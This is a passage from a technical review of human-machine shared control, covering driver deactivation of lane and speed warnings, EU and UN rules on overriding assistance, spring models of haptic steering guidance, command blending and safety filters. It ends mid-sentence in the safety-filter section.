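Drivers can usually switch off a warning they find annoying, and they have done so most with lane-departure warnings. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes a survey of Hondas at dealerships. Only a third had the lane warning on, while all but one had the collision warning on. The frequency of lane alerts probably explains much of the gap. With the lane warning on, drivers in the General Motors study received a median of 37.4 lane alerts per 100 miles, more than thirty times the rate of imminent-collision alerts.

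That study also suggests that drivers are more likely to keep vibrating warnings on than audible ones. Cadillac drivers could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and chose the seat 90% of the time. With the vibrating seat, the lane warning was off 38% of the time and the collision warning 6%. In Chevrolets, which offered only beeps, the figures were 71% and 17%. Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers may differ in other ways, so the seat may not account for the whole gap. Such differences can't explain why Cadillac drivers chose the seat over beeps, however, and a 2016 IIHS survey found that lane alerts by touch were 16% more likely to be on than alerts by sound.

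Drivers kept the lane warning off for a growing share of the time until about 10,000 miles, roughly a year of driving, so a trial of a few weeks would underestimate how many people eventually disable a warning.

More drivers now leave their lane systems on, but this is poor evidence that they have come to like lane warnings. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 cars checked at dealerships around Washington, DC, compared with 51% in 2016. But 99% of the cars could also steer themselves back into the lane, and most of those had the steering left on. Only 22 cars had a warning alone, and it was on in 13.

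Cox and colleagues found that lane systems were 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to use a settings menu to turn them off than if they could press a button. Because a menu makes refusal harder, drivers should have a quicker way to silence a single mistaken warning, since they may be busy, but disabling all future warnings can reasonably take longer. Some Mazdas work roughly this way, with a button that turns assistance off for the current trip and a menu for a lasting change. None of the 254 cars of this kind had the lane system turned off in the menu, but Cox and colleagues could not tell how often drivers used the button.

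### Speed assistance in the European Union

The EU has made many of these choices by law. Intelligent speed assistance reads speed-limit signs, uses map data or both, and reacts when the car exceeds the limit. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, it became compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose among four forms:

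| Form | When it starts, at a steady speed over the limit | Longest duration | How the driver overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | 5 seconds of sound | Carry on driving |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | 12 seconds of pedal signal | Keep pressing |
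| Stiffer pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds | Press against the resistance |
| Speed control, which reduces engine power | Within 1.5 seconds | No fixed limit | Press harder or deeper |

In the first two forms, the second signal comes after six seconds if the car is just over the limit and after three if it is at least 30% over. The Commission capped the duration of the warnings to reduce annoyance. A driver who holds a steady 60 in a 50 zone hears at most five seconds of sound and then no more until something changes, such as the driver slowing below the limit and exceeding it again. Manufacturers may also provide a button that silences a single warning.

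Speed control is a soft protection rather than a warning. Manufacturers are not allowed to require drivers to floor the pedal to overrule it, unless drivers choose that setting. Once a driver overrules it, speed control stays suspended until, for example, the car is back within the limit or enters an area with a lower one.

Drivers can also switch off the whole system or only its warning or speed control. It comes back on whenever they restart the car, so each refusal lasts for one trip. Switching it back on must not take more actions than switching it off, but the rules set no minimum number of actions for switching it off. In its *Response to draft Commission Delegated Regulation on ISA*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had asked that switching off require a sequence of actions, so that drivers would not confuse disabling the system with briefly overriding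 it.

ETSC also opposed the sound option. In its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*, it objected that nobody had tested the delayed sound in trials, simulators or the field. It cited a 2020 study in which drivers rated sound the most annoying form, and a survey by the carmakers' association ACEA, which put at 90% the likelihood that drivers would switch off a sound. The European Commission acknowledged concerns from the consultation that the sound might be ineffective and annoying, but kept it as an option.

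Drivers' behaviour in the United States lends some support to these doubts. Cox and colleagues found visual speed warnings switched on in 70% of the cars that had a speed-warning system, but audible warnings switched on in only 14% of the cars that offered them. Some manufacturers deliver cars with the audible warning off, so the low figure partly reflects drivers who never turned it on. The speed at which the warning sounds may also matter. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of US drivers would accept a sound at 10 miles an hour over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 miles an hour over. The European rules allow a tolerance of about 3%, or 1.5 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50.

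The evidence that speed assistance changes driving is better, but it comes from other designs. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) describes a Swedish trial in which several thousand drivers used various forms of speed assistance for more than a year, and every form reduced speeding. In a US study, warnings at 8 miles an hour over the limit greatly reduced speeding above that threshold among frequent speeders. Those drivers had volunteered, and neither trial tested a sound that starts seconds late and stops after five seconds.

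False alarms are less of a problem for speed warnings because speeding is common. If drivers were over the limit in one situation out of five, a system that detected 95% of speeding and gave false alarms in 5% of the other situations would be right in about 83% of its warnings. Many of those correct warnings would still annoy drivers who already know they are speeding and have chosen to.

The system can also have the wrong speed limit. The rules require it to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each type of road. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests of three cars by Thatcham Research in the UK. The worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed, while the best scored 98.4% and 90.3%. A car can be right for many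 kilometres on one stretch of motorway and still be wrong at every junction, where drivers are most likely to notice. It can give a false warning if its limit is too low, or miss a warning if the limit is too high. Thatcham Research argues that such errors lead drivers to switch the system off, but its accuracy tests did not measure that.

ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously. Drivers disabled lane keeping most often (56%), followed by speed assistance. The survey covers only professional drivers in one country and relies on self-reports.

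The regulation also created a better source of data. Manufacturers must report how long or how far people drive with each of the four forms of the system on and off, and how much they observe or override the limit. National authorities had to send the totals to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. Because the system resets whenever the car restarts, these reports could show whether drivers leave a stiff pedal switched on more than a warning sound, without the differences in default settings that complicate the American figures. Differences between buyers of different makes could still affect the comparison.

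## Guidance forces that a person can feel and overpower

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and the driver can override the motor by pushing back. How easy this is depends on how hard the motor pushes and which steering angle it pushes towards.

### From the road to a force at the hands

Abbink and colleagues describe "virtual fixtures", guidance forces that push a person away from a boundary and grow stronger as the boundary gets closer. A surgical robot can use them to keep an instrument out of a forbidden region while leaving the surgeon free everywhere else. Car systems more often pull the driver towards a preferred path, as lane-keeping guidance does.

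Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, describe a simple controller of the second kind. It repeats three steps:

1. It finds the point on the road's centre line nearest to the car and picks an aim point a fixed distance further along.
2. It works out how far the front wheels must turn to head for the aim point, corrects for the curve of the road, and converts the result into a target angle for the steering wheel.
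3. A motor twists the steering wheel towards that target.

If the car is 1 metre to the left of a straight centre line and parallel to it, and the aim point is 10 metres ahead, the front wheels need to point about 5.7 degrees to the right. Griffiths and Gillespie took the aim point from a model of how people steer, hoping the machine would then steer like the driver instead of against them.

The motor behaves like a spring. Its torque, or twisting force, is

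τ = ka × (θa − θ)

where θ is the actual angle of the steering wheel, θa is the machine's target and ka is the stiffness of the spring. Twice the distance from the target produces twice the torque.

A driver's arms behave in roughly the same way. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model both driver and machine as a spring with a damper. The dampers resist only movement, so they have no effect once the wheel is still. If the driver wants the angle θh and holds the wheel with stiffness kh, the wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

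kh × (θh − θ) + ka × (θa − θ) = 0

which gives

θ = (kh × θh + ka × θa) / (kh + ka)

Suppose a driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees right (+10) to avoid a pothole, while the machine's target is 10 degrees left (−10). The machine's stiffness is 5 newton-metres per radian. A driver who holds the wheel firmly, with a stiffness of 20, ends up with the wheel at (200 − 50) / 25, or +6 degrees. A relaxed driver with a stiffness of 2.5 ends up with it at (25 − 50) / 7.5, or about −3.3 degrees, so the car steers left even though the driver wants to go right.

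The driver's share of the result is kh / (kh + ka), which is 80% for the firm driver and 33% for the relaxed one. This share works like the arbitration weight in a blend, except that the driver sets it with their muscles instead of software setting it. Izadi and Ghasemi note that a driver's stiffness changes with grip, posture, muscle tension and whether they use one hand or two. A driver who takes a hand off the wheel to reach for a drink may therefore give the machine more authority without meaning to.

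Even the firm driver falls 4 degrees short. To reach the full 10 degrees, the driver has to match the machine's torque at that angle, which is 5 newton-metres per radian times a gap of 20 degrees (0.35 radians), or about 1.75 newton-metres.

The two-spring formula leaves out the force from the road. A moving car's tyres tend to straighten the front wheels, which adds a third spring centred on straight ahead. If its stiffness were also 5, the firm driver would get 5 degrees instead of 6. Drivers feel the road and the motor through the same wheel, so they can pick out the motor's push only if they know how the wheel would feel without it. Griffiths and Gillespie think experienced drivers can pick it out.

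### Choosing the stiffness

Abbink and colleagues call the strength of the machine's push the level of haptic authority. With no stiffness the driver steers alone, and with very high stiffness the machine in effect does. They distinguish haptic authority, which concerns only the forces on a single control, from Sheridan's better-known levels of automation, which can describe a machine's part in something as complex as running a power plant.

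A stiffer machine spring helps more when the machine is right and does more harm when it is wrong. The table applies the two-spring model to a driver with a stiffness of 20. In the second column, the driver and machine have the same target angle, and a disturbance applies a torque of 1 newton-metre to the wheel. In the other two columns, the machine's target is 20 degrees away from the driver's.

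| Machine's stiffness (newton-metres per radian) | Wheel moved by a knock | Wheel moved by a wrong target | Torque needed to cancel the wrong target completely |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7° | 1.0° | 0.35 newton-metres |
| 5 | 2.3° | 4.0° | 1.75 newton-metres |
| 20 | 1.4° | 10.0° | 7.0 newton-metres |

For this driver, raising the guidance stiffness from 1 to 20 cuts the effect of a knock by about half but makes a wrong target ten times as harmful. The extra stiffness helps a relaxed driver much more. With an arm stiffness of 2.5, the knock moves the wheel 16 degrees under the weakest guidance and only 2.5 degrees under the strongest, but the strongest guidance drags the wheel 18 degrees towards a wrong target. Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017) find the same trade-off in *Haptic guidance on demand*, using a fuller model that separates the stiffness of a person's arm from the corrections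 they make by eye.

The right level of authority depends on how often the machine is wrong, what the task is and who is driving. Abbink and colleagues complained that none of the studies they reviewed with a fixed level explained how the experimenters had chosen it, and trial and error seemed to be the usual method. They preferred to measure how performance and effort change with stiffness, or to calculate a value from a tested model of human arms. Fifteen years later, *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) still describes the tuning as often heuristic.

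### Light guidance in a driving simulator

In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie tested a deliberately weak spring on the steering wheel with 11 volunteers aged 20 to 63. A motor simulated the spring with a stiffness of 1.2 newton-metres per radian, up to a maximum torque of 0.82 newton-metres, which it reached when the wheel was about 39 degrees from the target.

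The volunteers drove at a constant 15 miles an hour, steering with their right hand, and tried to follow a yellow line down the middle of a winding road. Each drive lasted about five minutes and had thirty obstacles on the line. The controller could not detect the obstacles, so drivers had to push against the guidance to steer around them. Everyone drove with and without guidance under three conditions: with a normal view, with a blank screen that showed the road for one second whenever they pressed a key, and while identifying which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

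| Condition | Change in distance from the line with guidance | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal view | −30% | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| One-second glimpses | −41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Locating tones | −38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Guidance also reduced drivers' need to look at the road, as they asked for 29% fewer glimpses. They located the tones 18 milliseconds sooner. This difference is statistically reliable but small, equal to about 12 centimetres of travel at that speed.

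Griffiths and Gillespie measured the gains in line following only where the machine's target was right, because they left out the two seconds before each obstacle and the second after it. At the obstacles, the target was wrong. With a normal view, the collision percentages there work out at roughly two in 330 without guidance and nine in 330 with it. Although these counts are low, the increase was statistically significant with the normal view and with the one-second glimpses, but not in the tone task.

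Griffiths and Gillespie see the extra collisions as a natural result of guiding people along a line with obstacles on it. They suggest that a car could switch the guidance off and sound a warning when it detects an obstacle, or help the driver steer round it. Neither remedy works when the sensors miss an obstacle, which is when the driver most needs to overrule the machine. Lack of strength can hardly explain the collisions, since anyone who can drive can overcome 0.82 newton-metres. Perhaps drivers tried to turn as far as usual and the guidance slightly reduced the turn, as in the two-spring example, or perhaps they relied on the guidance and reacted late.

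### Letting the driver's grip set the stiffness

A fixed stiffness is a compromise between moments when the machine is right and moments when it is wrong. Smisek and colleagues let people adjust the stiffness as they worked by squeezing the control. People usually grip harder when they stiffen their arms, so force sensors in the handle can detect this stiffening without requiring people to learn a new command.

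A person may grip tightly because they are fighting a gust of wind and would welcome more help, or because they are fighting the guidance and want less of it. Smisek and colleagues therefore built one version of the guidance that stiffened as the grip tightened and another that softened, both with a stiffness between 0.5 and 5 newton-metres per radian. They compared these with no guidance and with fixed guidance at each end of that range.

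Eight employees of the European Space Agency used a small handle to keep a dot on a winding track on a screen. Each 130-second trial included eight faults, each lasting two to four seconds. In some trials the motor pushed the handle off course while the guidance stayed correct. In others the guidance aimed 0.3 radians (17 degrees) to one side of the track, as a car's might if its camera picked up the lines of the neighbouring lane.

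When the guidance was wrong, people resisted the softening version with an average of 4.8 newtons less force than they used against strong fixed guidance, and 1.8 newtons less than against the stiffening version. The softening version's stiffness fell by about 2 newton-metres per radian, as intended. It also fell by about 1 newton-metre per radian when the push came from outside and the guidance would have helped, though people still stayed on the track better than with weak guidance or none.

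The stiffening version did not soften measurably when the guidance was wrong. It was also tiring, because during ordinary tracking people had to squeeze about 5 newtons harder than with the softening version.

People were not more accurate when the guidance was easier to resist. They kept to the track well even against strong wrong guidance, by pushing harder, and they strayed less under weak fixed guidance than with either grip-controlled version. The case for the softening design is therefore that it helps nearly as much as strong guidance in normal use and takes less effort to resist.

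The participants also knew before each trial which kind of disturbance was coming and had practised with it. A driver on the road would have to work out whether the wind or the machine was pushing them before knowing whether to relax or squeeze. The experiment had only eight participants and used a perfectly regular track, so it is better evidence that the mechanism works than that drivers would use it well.

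### Conflict between driver and machine

The driver and the machine can push against each other for several reasons. The machine's sensors may have picked the wrong lane or missed an obstacle, or the driver may want to change lanes while the machine is set to stay in one. They may also agree about the destination and differ only in driving style. Smisek and colleagues found that people opposed strong guidance even when it was correct, and suggest that the drivers preferred to cut the curves slightly while the machine kept to the middle.

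Smisek and colleagues measured conflict by comparing the person's force with the machine's at every instant. If both pushed the same way, the conflict was zero. If they pushed in opposite directions, the conflict was the smaller of the two forces, because that is how much cancels out. For example, if a person pushes left with 3 newtons and the machine pushes right with 2, the conflict is 2 newtons. Averaging these values over a drive gives a single score.

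Smisek and colleagues point out that weak guidance will nearly always get a good (low) score on this measure because it cannot push hard. A low score may mean that the guidance matches the driver's steering or that it is too weak to oppose it, so an assessor also needs to know the stiffness.

The two-spring model suggests two ways to reduce conflict. At rest, the opposing torque is

kh × ka / (kh + ka) × (θh − θa)

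In the pothole example, with the firm driver, this comes to 1.40 newton-metres. Halving the machine's stiffness reduces it to 0.78. Halving the gap between the two targets instead reduces it to 0.70 and, unlike halving the stiffness, keeps all of the machine's resistance to knocks. This makes it attractive to fit the machine's path to the driver, for example by letting it take curves a little tighter for someone who always does. Smisek and colleagues consider this promising but did not test it, and they would keep the adjusted path within the limits of the task. Otherwise the machine could reinforce a driver's bad habits. Fitting the path to a driver's habits also does not help with an obstacle that only the driver has seen.

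Izadi and Ghasemi instead have software adjust the stiffness continuously. Their controller predicts a short way ahead and chooses the stiffness and damping that minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: how far the wheel is from the angle the driver wants, how far it is from the machine's target, and how much torque passes between them. In simulations of a car avoiding an obstacle, the controller lowered the stiffness when the aim was to leave control with the driver, and conflict fell. When the simulated driver steered too little to avoid the obstacle, the controller raised the stiffness and took over.

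The same mechanism can therefore make a machine easier or harder to overrule, depending on how the designer sets it. A real version would also have to estimate the angle the driver wants, since no sensor can read it directly, and an error could make the machine stiffen against a driver who is right. No human driver tested the method in this work.

In the most encouraging recent study, Huijsing and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a design with a separate feedforward channel, which supplies steering torque for a coming curve before the car strays. In a driving simulator, drivers' acceptance rose as the support in this channel increased, up to a level of 1. Torque conflict fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%, and drivers kept closer to the intended path.

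This result is probably compatible with the finding that people oppose strong guidance, because the two kinds of strength differ. A stiff spring resists every departure from its path, including a harmless one, whereas feedforward torque can supply much of the steering torque in a curve without making the wheel stiffer to turn. If so, designers should increase support for the path that driver and machine share before they increase the stiffness that resists leaving it. But high acceptance, low effort and little conflict are to be expected when driver and machine are steering the same way, so they are weak evidence about how easily a driver could override a wrong turn.

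### The legal limit on overriding force

Many countries apply vehicle rules that governments agree at the United Nations. One of these, UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, requires that drivers be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action, which rules out a locked steering wheel or any other hard protection. It also limits the force they may need to 50 newtons at the steering wheel for lane keeping, automated lane changes and the short corrections that return a drifting car to its lane. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes these rules, gives the same limit for emergency steering, which swerves or holds the car in its lane to avoid a collision.

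Fifty newtons is about the weight of 5 kilograms. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, it produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, almost exactly the friction that Muslim and Itoh used for soft protection in their simulator. It is also more than eleven times the most that Griffiths and Gillespie's motor could exert, and even at that lower level their drivers hit more obstacles. A system can therefore stay well within the 50-newton limit and still affect where a driver ends up.

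The regulation describes how to test most of these functions on a track:

| Function | How the driver overrides it in the test |
|---|---|
| Lane correction | Drives so that the car starts to leave its lane, then forces the wheel against the correction |
| Lane keeping | Lets the car steer itself round a curve without touching the wheel, then turns out of the lane |
| Automated lane change | Starts a lane change, then holds the wheel firmly to keep the car straight, once in each direction |
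| Emergency steering | No track test of overriding force |

In the first three, the testers record the driver's force on the wheel, and the car passes if that force stays within 50 newtons. The manufacturer must also provide documents showing that the limit holds over the whole operating range.

Those documents matter a great deal for lane keeping because the test curve is very gentle. For a car travelling at 60 to 100 kilometres an hour, the sideways acceleration is only 0.40 to 0.45 metres per second squared, which at 100 kilometres an hour corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 1.8 kilometres. The rules allow systems that steer through curves at up to 3 metres per second squared. The motor may have to work much harder in a tight bend, and the evidence for the limit there comes from the documents.

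For emergency steering, the manufacturer only has to explain how the design keeps the force within 50 newtons. The track tests check whether the car gives its warnings on time and stays in its lane. One test also checks for false interventions by driving the car towards a thin plastic sheet on the road, which it must ignore. A measured force would be most useful for emergency steering, because that is when the driver has the least time to overcome it.

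These details come from the regulation's 03 series of amendments, and an assessor should check them against the version that applies to a given car. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a 2020 supplement that added tolerances to resolve measurement problems in the lane-keeping and lane-change tests. It also lists a later 04 series.

UNECE's newer *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that continuously help with both steering and speed and go beyond what Regulation 79 permits. It defines a driver override as any action that temporarily intervenes in the assistance through the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering. Drivers can therefore override the system without overpowering it at the wheel, although braking is a poor substitute for steering when the car is heading for the wrong lane.

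## Blending commands and correcting them automatically

A driver who disagrees with a guiding force on the steering wheel can push harder against it, as in the spring model. In a blend, software sets how much the person's command counts, so pushing harder helps only as far as the software's weighting and the control's end stops allow.

### The blending formula

With α for the person's arbitration weight, uh for their command and ur for the machine's, the usual weighted sum is

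u = α × uh + (1 − α) × ur

Suppose every command lies between −1 (full right) and +1 (full left), and the person steers fully left while the machine steers fully right.

| Person's weight (α) | Resulting command | Range the person can reach while the machine steers fully right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −1 to −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | −1 to +0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | −1 to +0.8 |

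Against full opposition, the most a person with weight α can achieve is a command of 2α − 1. If their weight is below 0.5, they cannot turn left at all. At 0.5 the vehicle goes straight on, which neither of them commanded, and at 0.7 the person gets less than half the turn they asked for. If they need a command of +0.6 to clear an obstacle, their weight must be at least 0.8.

A person whose input has a weight of 0.3 can cancel an opposing machine command of up to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A designer can keep the override working by raising the person's weight, α, or by capping the machine's command. With α at 0.5 and the machine capped at 0.4, the blended command is always at least +0.3 when the person steers fully left. An assessor needs to know the weight, the largest command the machine can give and the sharpest manoeuvre the person might need.

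The formula also assumes that there is an intermediate command between any two commands. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, point out that no single definite command lies between "up" and "right", so they blend probabilities instead. With a weight of 0.7 on the person's command, for example, a robot would follow the person's "up" 70% of the time and the machine's "right" the rest of the time. But on any one move the person's command may have no effect, so this is a poor form of override when a single move matters.

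### When the average of two safe paths is unsafe

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead of a robot, and the middle of the robot must pass at least 1 metre to either side of the obstacle's centre. The person steers to pass 2 metres to the left and the machine steers to pass 2 metres to the right, so both paths are safe. If the paths combine in the same way as the commands, the robot passes 4α − 2 metres to the left, where α is the weight on the person's command. It therefore hits the obstacle for every α between 0.25 and 0.75, and with equal weights it heads straight for the obstacle's centre.

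Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that this is a general weakness of linear blending. He describes the person's likely paths and the machine's possible paths as probability distributions, and adds a function that scores how well a machine path agrees with the person's. The best path has the highest probability when all three are combined.

Trautman shows that if each distribution has a single bell-shaped peak, the best path is exactly a linear blend. The person's weight is σ / (σ + γ), where σ is the variance of the machine's path and γ is how loosely that path has to follow the person's. With γ at 1, a variance of 4 gives the person a weight of 0.8, and a variance of 0.25 gives them 0.2. The person gets more weight when the variance is high because many machine paths are then nearly as good as the best one.

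This result fails when the distribution has several peaks, such as one on each side of an obstacle. In one of Trautman's examples, the person has chosen a safe path close to the machine's second-best path, but the machine's top-ranked path goes round the other side. Blending the person's path with the top-ranked one at nearly equal weights causes a collision. Giving the machine most of the weight overrules the person's safe choice, and giving the person most of the weight leaves them without help. Trautman's method would consider both machine paths and choose the second-best, because it fits what the person is doing.

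His theorem is worded too strongly. He states that a linear blend is suboptimal whenever either distribution has several peaks, but concedes that the blend is still optimal if the person's preferred path happens to lie close to the machine's top-ranked one. He also claims that the result holds for any definition of agreement. That cannot be quite right, because if agreement has no weight, the best path is the machine's top-ranked one, which a blend reproduces with α at 0. "Best" also means best according to his own model, and he ran no experiments. The weaker conclusion, that averaging is unreliable when there is more than one good way round, is still important for designers.

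A simpler remedy would be for the machine to replan on the side the person has chosen, then blend its path with the person's. Trautman objects that this uses the same evidence about the person twice, once in the plan and again in the average. This double use does make the blending weight harder to interpret, but two paths on the same side of an obstacle usually average to a path on that side, which avoids the collision.

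### Fixed weights

The easiest way to set α is to choose a number and leave it. Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, used 0.5, chosen by trial and judgement. Their system uses a laser to map the obstacles around the robot, finds the gaps and picks the direction that scores best, with a preference for going straight ahead. It then averages its own command with the one from the operator's joypad.

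Three expert operators drove a simulated robot through a 24-by-24-metre disaster site. To imitate a poor radio link, Pappas and colleagues delayed the commands by one second and cut the video to 2.5 frames a second. They placed extra obstacles at random before each run. Each operator made four runs with blending and four without.

Blending cut the average time per run from 205.1 to 158.3 seconds and average collisions from 2.8 to 0.25. These are large improvements, but the statistical tests treat twelve pairs of runs by three people as independent, and the operators had an unusually difficult link. Without blending, they often either stopped to wait for the robot to respond or overcorrected and began to weave.

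Pappas and colleagues suggest from informal observation that useful weights lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In the obstacle example, every weight in that range causes a collision. Their robot probably avoided this because the machine recalculated its command as the robot moved. Once the operator had started to turn left, the machine would tend to choose the gap on the left too. This gives the operator some influence that the formula does not show, but there may not be enough time for it when the robot is close to an obstacle.

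They expect a varying weight to work better than a fixed one. The machine's share could rise when the operator is overloaded or the link is poor, and the operator's could rise when the robot is stuck or has to make a precise manoeuvre. Raising the machine's share would weaken the override just when a struggling operator might be least able to notice a machine error.

### Weights that follow the machine's confidence

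Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa's *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013) made confidence the usual basis for varying the machine's share of control. The machine infers the person's goal from their movements, such as which cup they are steering a robot arm towards, and takes a larger share as its confidence increases. One rule sets the machine's share to 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the inferred goal and D is the distance at which help begins. If D is 40 centimetres, the machine has a quarter of the control at 30 centimetres from the cup and three quarters at 10.

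Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggested that the right amount of help depends on the machine's confidence and on the user.

In an experiment by Oh and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart, sixteen people with little or no experience of robots used a joystick to steer a simulated arm, pick up a cylinder and carry it past a pole. When another object stood close to the target, the linear blend, which used the cautious version of Dragan and Srinivasa's rule, often assigned high confidence to the wrong object and helped users towards it. They then had to give exaggerated commands in the opposite direction to escape.

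Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set the weight in almost the opposite way. They had a robot insert a peg into a hole using only an approximate position for the hole. The machine was good at crossing open space but likely to fail at the surface, so they set the person's weight equal to the probability that the machine would fail, which rose as the robot got closer. In their formula, that probability is about 2% when the peg is two standard deviations from the expected surface, 16% at one and 50% at the surface itself.

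Both rules can be sensible because they concern different kinds of confidence. Getting closer to a cup makes it clearer which cup the person wants, but it doesn't correct an error in the machine's estimate of the cup's position. A designer should therefore identify the machine's most likely mistake before deciding whether the weight should rise or fall.

Owan and colleagues had to smooth the weight with a filter whose time constant was 0.08 seconds, because control switched rapidly back and forth when the person and the machine were far apart near the surface. They also extend the rule to several independent kinds of failure by multiplying the probabilities together, which gives the chance that all the failures happen at once. If any one of them would spoil the task, two failures with a 50% chance each leave a 75% chance of trouble, yet the formula would give the person a weight of only 25%.

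With the basic rule on a real robot, a person and the machine together tolerated errors in the hole's position more than five times as large as the machine could handle alone. This shows the benefit of adding a person, but not how much the machine improved on what a person could do alone.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A machine that waits until it is confident of the person's goal may give little help until the task is nearly over. In *Shared autonomy via hindsight optimization for teleoperation and teaming* (2018), Shervin Javdani and colleagues have the machine consider all the possible goals. It estimates how much effort would remain for each goal after each possible movement, weights the estimates by the probability of each goal, and chooses the movement with the lowest average. If the person might want either of two cups on the far side of a table, moving forward helps with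 both, so the machine can start moving before it knows which one they want.

An exact solution would have to account for everything the machine might later learn about the person's goal, which is too much to compute. Javdani and colleagues approximate it by assuming that uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. This speeds up the computation but gives the machine no reason to move in ways that would reveal what the person wants.

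One study compared a method that predicts the person's goal before blending commands with one that considers all the goals. People finished sooner and gave fewer commands with the second method, but their ratings were mixed because some disliked giving up control in exchange for speed. Oh and colleagues cite this study and another, in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot, and report that some users preferred to keep control even though they took longer.

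These preferences need not be mistakes. Time and effort are easy to measure, but a person who uses a robot arm every day may also care about doing things their own way, or may not trust a machine that is usually right. If the task is not dangerous, it makes sense to let users choose how much weight the machine's commands get. A designer who relied only on performance figures would give the machine too much control.

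Oh and colleagues tried to reduce this trade-off by reshaping the person's command instead of adding a second one. Their software measures how sharply the machine's preferred action changes from place to place. In open space it leaves the command nearly unchanged, and near an obstacle or a goal it stretches the command in some directions and shrinks it in others. It does this by multiplying the command by a matrix. If that matrix is positive-definite, as their theory requires, the result always points at least partly in the direction the person is steering.

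In the same experiment with 16 people, this method took an average of 12.7 seconds, compared with 15.2 for the linear blend, and kept the gripper further from the pole at its closest approach (7.4 centimetres compared with 6.6). It also followed people's commands more closely. The average difference between the commanded direction and the robot's actual direction was equivalent to a constant angle of about 21 degrees, compared with 36 for the blend. The study reports no ratings of how much control people felt they had.

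### Hidden contributions

The objection that pilots cannot tell what a blended autopilot is adding to their commands applies to every system that blends control. Suppose an operator gives a command of +0.8 and the robot moves as if the command were +0.2. The machine might be steering gently the other way (−0.4) with half the weight in the blend, or steering straight ahead with three quarters of it. The ground might also be slippery. The operator would need to respond differently in each case, but can't tell which it is by watching the robot.

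One response is to let the operator feel the machine's contribution. Owan and colleagues pull the operator's hand towards the machine's path with a virtual spring, whose stiffness rises from 10 to 75 newtons per metre as the machine's share of control increases. If the hand is 2 centimetres from the path, the pull ranges from 0.2 newtons when the machine has no control to 1.5 newtons when it has full control. The operator can feel where the machine would go and, to some extent, how confident it is, though the same pull can reflect different levels of confidence depending on how far the hand is from the path. When the machine is wrong, the operator must also work against the pull, which is stronger the more confident the machine is.

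Designers can instead show the software's contribution on a screen. In the racing experiment described below, arrows showed drivers how far the software had changed their steering, braking and acceleration. Both kinds of automatic correction in the comparison included the arrows, so the experiment didn't isolate their effect. A driver in a fast corner may also have no time to read them.

Another reply is that some operators do not want the details. Pappas and colleagues report that their operators needed only to indicate a general direction, and felt that the robot was steering itself. This is reasonable for an operator with a one-second delay who has chosen to delegate the small movements. The defence is weaker when the machine is pursuing a different goal from the operator's, because smooth blending would then make the difference harder to notice.

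### Safety filters

A blend affects every command, including those that need no correction, whereas a safety filter acts only to prevent a defined failure.

The designer first specifies the failure set, which is every situation that counts as a failure, such as touching a wall. The software then needs a safety value for the current situation. This is the smallest margin from failure that will occur from now on if the vehicle does everything possible to stay safe. A negative value means failure is already unavoidable.

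For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the safety value is 5 metres. When the wall is 25 metres ahead, the value is zero, and the car must brake fully at once to avoid a crash. At 20 metres the value is −5 metres, and braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the road is clear for another 20 metres.

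*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), by a Princeton University team separate from the Stuttgart one, compares two filters built on this value. A last-resort filter passes on the person's command unchanged while the safety value is above zero. At zero it replaces the command with the safest one available. In the example, if the driver had not touched the brake, the filter would apply full braking all at once, 25 metres from the wall.

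The Princeton team's own filter instead makes the smallest change that stops the safety value from falling too fast. Thirty times a second, it looks for the command closest to the person's that keeps at least a fraction γ of the present value. They set γ to 0.7. If the driver in the example keeps a constant speed, the car loses 0.67 metres of margin at each step, so the filter starts to act when the margin falls to about 2.2 metres:

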